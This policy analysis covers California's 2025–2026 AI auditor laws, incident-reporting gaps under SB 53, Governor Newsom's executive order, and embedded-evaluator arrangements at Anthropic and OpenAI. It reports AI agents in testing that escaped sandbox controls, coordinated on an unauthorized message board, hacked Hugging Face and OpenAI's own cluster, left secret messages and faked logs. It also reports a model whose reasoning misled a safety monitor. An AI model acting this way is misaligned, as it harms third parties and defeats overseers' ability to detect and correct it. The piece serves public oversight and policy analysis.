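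The rules on conflicts of interest are more precise than those in SB 813. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship with the company could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the company. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

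The rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit became weaker. In 2025 California Assembly staff reported amendments that tightened the limits on moving between auditors and the companies they audited, and a later version of the bill barred an auditor from accepting a job at the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work at a frontier developer could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

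Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If GovOps finds that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. They have long experience checking internal controls, but it is less clear whether they can recognize a dangerous model.

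The auditor's report must describe the audit's scope and results, suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and explain whether the company followed the internal safety standards that the audit covered. It must also identify gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Without this requirement, a company could show an auditor very little and advertise the clean result. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, but does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

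Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the GovOps website. GovOps may investigate, remove an auditor that has violated the law, and refer the case to the Attorney General, but must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The auditor's employees are protected if they report that their employer is breaking these rules, but not if they report a danger they discover at the company they are auditing, so this protection does not fill the gap in SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

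Running the registry may be expensive. GovOps estimated in 2025 that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees from 50 registered auditors had covered the lower figure, each auditor would have paid $100,000 a year. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, as LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records, and it did not advance again until 2026.

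### How the two laws fit together, and what they leave out

Anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws will have to register, including any IVO that does so, but recognition as an IVO is optional. The definitions do not match perfectly, because SB 813 defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but also provides that an IVO need not audit legal compliance. A research group that only tests models for dangerous capabilities could therefore probably become an IVO. The timetable is also awkward, because GovOps must be ready for IVOs a year before the registry has to open.

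The requirements in SB 813 and AB 1405 apply only to auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to "California's new audit requirements". SB 813 expressly provides that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. AB 1405 controls who may conduct certain audits but doesn't require any.

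Other governments had gone further or were considering it. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish summaries of the auditor's reports. It also gives the state's attorney general and emergency agency access to the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June would have required large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) and give it access to staff and unredacted records.

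In California, a frontier developer might volunteer for an audit to reassure customers or to have evidence to show a jury. But the developers most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well, and a developer that expects a bad report can legally refuse to be audited.

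## July to September 2026: AI break-ins and the governor's executive order

Newsom signed the two auditor laws at the end of a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside organizations' computer systems. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. For these tests, the developer turns off safeguards that normally stop a model from attacking anything and gives it an artificial target, so the tests are safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

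### What the models reached, and who noticed

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing several models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around its controls, set up an unauthorized message board and shared what they found. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

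The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on other online services, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first statement. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Its staff connected the alarm to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the incident on 21 July. Five weeks later, a fuller account from OpenAI showed that agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team had noticed some of this activity by the end of that month, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff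 rebuilt the affected system. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected. One model reached a company database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and a third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations on 27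 July and at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

The search had missed a fourth incident, an intrusion in January. Anthropic's staff found it in August because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems. In its September assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic reported that it had then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

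The assessment also corrected the company's first explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. Staff later re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets relying so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the public had only the milder explanation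 for more than a month.

Other cases emerged in August and September. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

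### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting to OES applies only to a "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. Three clearly do not fit the Hugging Face case, because they require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

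The fourth kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each of these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and were not certain that the incident met any of them.

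On deception, they noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported from their investigation that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

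The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. "This behavior" in the statute means deceiving the developer, but OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the incident arguably met this condition, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exception as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

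They had the most trouble with the last condition. A break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage seemed to them far from the mass casualties or enormous losses in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. One could answer that the definition expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". However, the statute does not specify how much evidence of increased risk is enough. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that the incident does not, it does not have to tell the state that it considered the question.

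At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, OES deputy director Jonathan Snow testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings 16 days later. In December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still considered it unclear whether any incident of the past year had met the threshold. Her caution seems justified for the Hugging Face case, given the evidence of faked logs.

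Anthropic's four incidents would be harder to bring under the law. The company found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions, so the fourth category would probably not apply, even though one of the intrusions went unnoticed for seven months. The 15-day deadline would not have helped either, because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its old test records may never have anything to report.

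Arnold and Llerena also criticized the definition because a developer must establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before it has to report. Officials need the report to find out whether those things are true. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose safety and security failures. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so companies could have withheld similar incidents from those states too.

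Even if OpenAI had been required to report, officials might have learned little. OES must ask developers for the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI would not have had to say how long the problem went unnoticed or whether employees had seen earlier signs of it. The public would have learned even less, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

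### What the public learned from the companies

Most of what the public knew by September came from the companies or from investigators to whom they had given access. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access, on terms it set. Their investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised their report but told Mission Local that it left open what OpenAI knew and when. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have pursued that question.

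In July, KQED pointed out that other developers might have had incidents they had not disclosed, and Meta disclosed its own case soon afterwards. On 3 August, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

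OpenAI narrowly defined the incidents that developers would have to monitor for as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the week in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network. The second event may be more alarming to someone worried about losing control of AI. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

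### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The state could also get information by subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

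According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, the public had learned of no more than a third of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, and would not have known about the rest without the investigation. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the total depends on what counts as losing control.

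Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that he also argues nobody knows the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

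Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. A court order would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size. The suit could also make internal records public, but Bonta filed it almost six months after agents first reached the internet.

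### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after he signed the auditor laws. The State of California justified the order by citing apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". It also blamed the President and congressional leaders for failing to act.

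The order's first two instructions told GovOps to carry out the auditor laws sooner. The agency must publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. It must also set up the registry of AI auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 required. Newsom could set earlier deadlines for his own agency, but he could not make AI companies hire the auditors without a new law.

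He therefore gave GovOps until 16 November to consult OES and national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. GovOps had to assess whether four possible changes were technically feasible and likely to work.

Every large frontier developer would have to embed state-designated IVOs in its laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations. At OpenAI, a verifier with access to the internal team's observations in May might have taken them to someone with the authority to stop the tests. But the order did not specify what verifiers could see or whom they would tell, and an IVO that came only for periodic audits could have missed those weeks.

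**Verified safety documents.** An independent body would check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file. This could be useful because a company can publish a mistaken assessment in good faith, as Anthropic's revision of its July account shows. However, the order referred to standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". This wording could let a private body decide which standard was good enough, which would give developers a reason to look for an undemanding verifier.

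The third change would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and an IVO would keep checking that it worked. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but this proposal adds a continuing outside test. A switch would have been of limited use in the summer's incidents because the companies did not know they had anything to stop. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, the day its alarm went off, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier.

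**A wider definition of incidents** would require developers to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kinds that had recently come to light. This would fix the most obvious gap in SB 53, and it is the only one of the four changes that would not depend on IVOs. It would still rely on companies to discover the incidents.

GovOps had 59 days to answer. California had not yet recognized any IVOs, and under the order's timetable GovOps would not publish the criteria for recognizing them until the following May.

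## October and November 2026: outside assessors admitted by agreement

While GovOps was preparing its answer, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their offices under private agreements that no law required. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had committed the company to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

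Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only company staff are using might sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on factors that model tests cannot measure, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

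METR had already carried out a smaller, one-month exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons about a task). The autumn agreements were supposed to give assessors longer and closer access.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

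Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, and can use tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

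Anthropic explained its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but it cannot publish everything behind its decisions, because some of the information would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks, with as much of the evidence as they can share. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, own no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

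Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

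OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering particular questions. Depending on the question, assessors may see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

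Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They will check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This resembles an audit more than an open-ended evaluation because the assessors can check whether the company's records contradict each claim.

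METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to look for and design its own experiments, but only within that run. The two organizations have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, following a stress test that METR published as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

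Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the shortest assignment. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the material its staff may see: a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

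Goodfire is an odd member of the group because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make the models safer, but California's 2025 working group would probably have called Goodfire a second-party contractor.

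### How the terms differ

**Access to employees.** METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers for the assessment it published in November. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can freely interview only employees the company has approved in advance. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

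Assessors' access to staff matters because a warning can stay within one team, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. An assessor who could read staff messages or talk informally with a worried engineer might have connected what one team saw in May with the outage in July. An assessor limited to a list of approved contacts would have needed to know whom to ask for. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a procedure for confirming things they learn informally.

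That procedure gives OpenAI some control over how a report can use employees' statements. Apollo Research may not publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There is a reasonable case for checking what one engineer remembers before publishing it as fact. But an employee's account may be most useful when it contradicts the company's, which is also when OpenAI has the least incentive to confirm it.

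Neither company gave assessors an unlimited right to see the systems and documents they asked for. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR got more access in the autumn than it expected (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

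Transluce employees also need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with valuable secrets needs some control over who enters the building, but it could also use that control to keep out an assessor it found troublesome.

**Payment.** METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models, and METR spent most of them on analysing data. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that METR's supply could be worth millions of dollars. Tokens are a less tempting payment than cash if an organization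 uses them only for its research, but METR would have to replace them if it lost Anthropic's goodwill.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will receive a copy before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo Research can both explain how the removals affected their conclusions. METR negotiated a similar right at Anthropic.

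OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its rules refer to "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security, where researchers often give a company time to fix a weakness before describing it publicly. Such a delay can protect people, but it can also mean that a warning about a model appears after the company has replaced that model.

The most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement is that it may not publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it can study at least one of them. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could inform OpenAI but could not warn the public. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions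 to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organization under assessment.

The agreements at OpenAI are pilots with limited assignments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic promised "ongoing" access, so METR's staff may stay much longer. Gyges argued, however, that the company could remove them if they became inconvenient. A bank cannot remove a government supervisor, and a state mandate could give an auditor the same protection.

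Gyges also thought METR was too small to monitor Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a stronger objection to the banking comparison than to the agreement, because six people could investigate a few important claims even though they could not follow everything at a frontier developer.

Anthropic's terms are closer to what the two chief executives had promised. Transluce warned that its access at OpenAI was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions OpenAI had given them, but concluded that the program did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Starting with a pilot was reasonable, but the assessors had less access than Altman's pledge suggested.

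### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before METR staff had employee-like access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) judged the survey too small and its questions too coarse to establish much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research considerably before it could do the work alone.

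METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. A careful outsider could therefore find faults in Anthropic's argument, but needed other evidence to believe the conclusion. Such evidence is harder to get for unreleased models, which the public has had no chance to use.

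Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers examined that judgment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the new access, and did not benefit from that access. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the researchers' conclusions did not change while the company was checking the text.

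Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the company had trained them well or could reliably stop them. This reason is less reassuring because the company is working to make its models more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

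The internal version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with the overall rating and still been too optimistic about the safeguards. METR reached this view by reading a fuller copy of one document, without interviews or access to the company's systems.

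METR's reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but not the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The report disclosed that Anthropic had run conversations with contractors without these filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

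### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's most detailed findings appeared on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff had investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. Such acceleration matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and correct problems in each model. If the process went far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement.

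The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and read the private version of the August risk report. Their work shows what close access can achieve, but most of it took place before Anthropic announced its terms in October, so it does not fully test them.

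Most of the METR team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a clear test of success. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, meaning that a year of work would produce about as much progress as 16 months or three years had before.

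The estimate rested partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted a trend to the scores and found that since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks was distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

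METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks alone would only weakly support the claim that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but METR also relied on interviews and on internal evidence that it could not publish.

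Some of the most useful data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. Their scores made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. METR also learned when particular models had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Someone who tracked only public releases would have missed models that were already helping Anthropic's researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so its findings depend on the company's test results and records.

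The causes were harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher said AI had made it practical to try ideas people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

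METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled and one could simply divide the increase between causes, the company would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR stressed that the guess was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the improvement came from AI.

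Even so, access to the private report revealed a difference the public could not have found. Brinsa recounted that in August Anthropic had publicly described a large speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was only slightly below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

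Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but it would have led most readers to think the company was comfortably below a threshold it had nearly reached and might already have passed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But its access also gave it reason to think the company was closer to a danger point than the public statement implied, and it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

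### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but the table was limited because some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

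Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second reason is plausibly about safety as well as business, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. METR repeated the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reported.

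The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly pointed to one answer. But an economist or a researcher at another company might have interpreted the same records differently, and they could not see them. Readers also could not tell whether Anthropic had removed only what would have helped its competitors.

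Anthropic's formal powers were a poor guide to how much it would remove. It could have vetoed METR's entire October review but removed nothing. In the November assessment, which was based on much closer access, it withheld most of the best evidence, probably because that assessment drew on more data about how Anthropic trains its models. Closer access gives an assessor more to report, including more that the company has a reason to keep secret.

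OpenAI's new assessors had not yet published anything comparable. Transluce was to begin its six weeks on site in early December and finish around mid-January 2027.

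## 18 November 2026: what the state report recommends

GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends some version of each of the four changes to the law that Newsom had asked about. It also goes beyond his questions, mainly by proposing that the state write safety standards itself.

Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, presented the report in Washington. He urged Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or at least treat it as a minimum for national law, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

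### Who wrote it

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September, less than eight weeks before the deadline. Jason Goldman helped lead product development at Google and Twitter in their early years, and later became the White House's first Chief Digital Officer. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House science office. Rob Reich studies the governance of new technology at Stanford and has advised the US AI Safety Institute. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he cited guidance that the institute had yet to publish. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea of regulatory markets with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

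According to the Governor of California's release, GovOps wrote the report after consulting this panel and OES. Newsom's order had called for the same process. Lost Coast Outpost, however, credited the recommendations to the panel. GovOps has an interest in the outcome, since it is already responsible for recognizing IVOs and would probably be the agency to license them.

Nelson, one of the advisers, accused large technology companies of "a cavalier attitude toward risk". Reich, another adviser, complained that the cafeteria serving sandwiches to a frontier developer's employees gets more oversight than the AI models those employees design.

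Hadfield's influence on the report is the easiest to see. Legislators had taken most of her regulatory market out of SB 813, and GovOps wanted to restore two important parts: requirements set by government and a duty on companies to submit to private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, congratulated her by name and called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of IVOs. But Hadfield and Clark had wanted companies to choose their own regulators, while GovOps raised the possibility that state officials would choose for them.

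### Standards written by the state

The day before the report came out, Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no law sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. GovOps recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. In the virology example, the state could decide what score makes a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, so a company could no longer pass its audit by setting its own threshold too high.

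The recommendation partly answers Newsom's question about verifying the safety documents that companies must file. The state's order could have let an IVO decide which standard was adequate. GovOps would give that decision to the government and leave auditors to check compliance. This is an improvement, although a developer might still look for an auditor that interpreted the state's standard generously.

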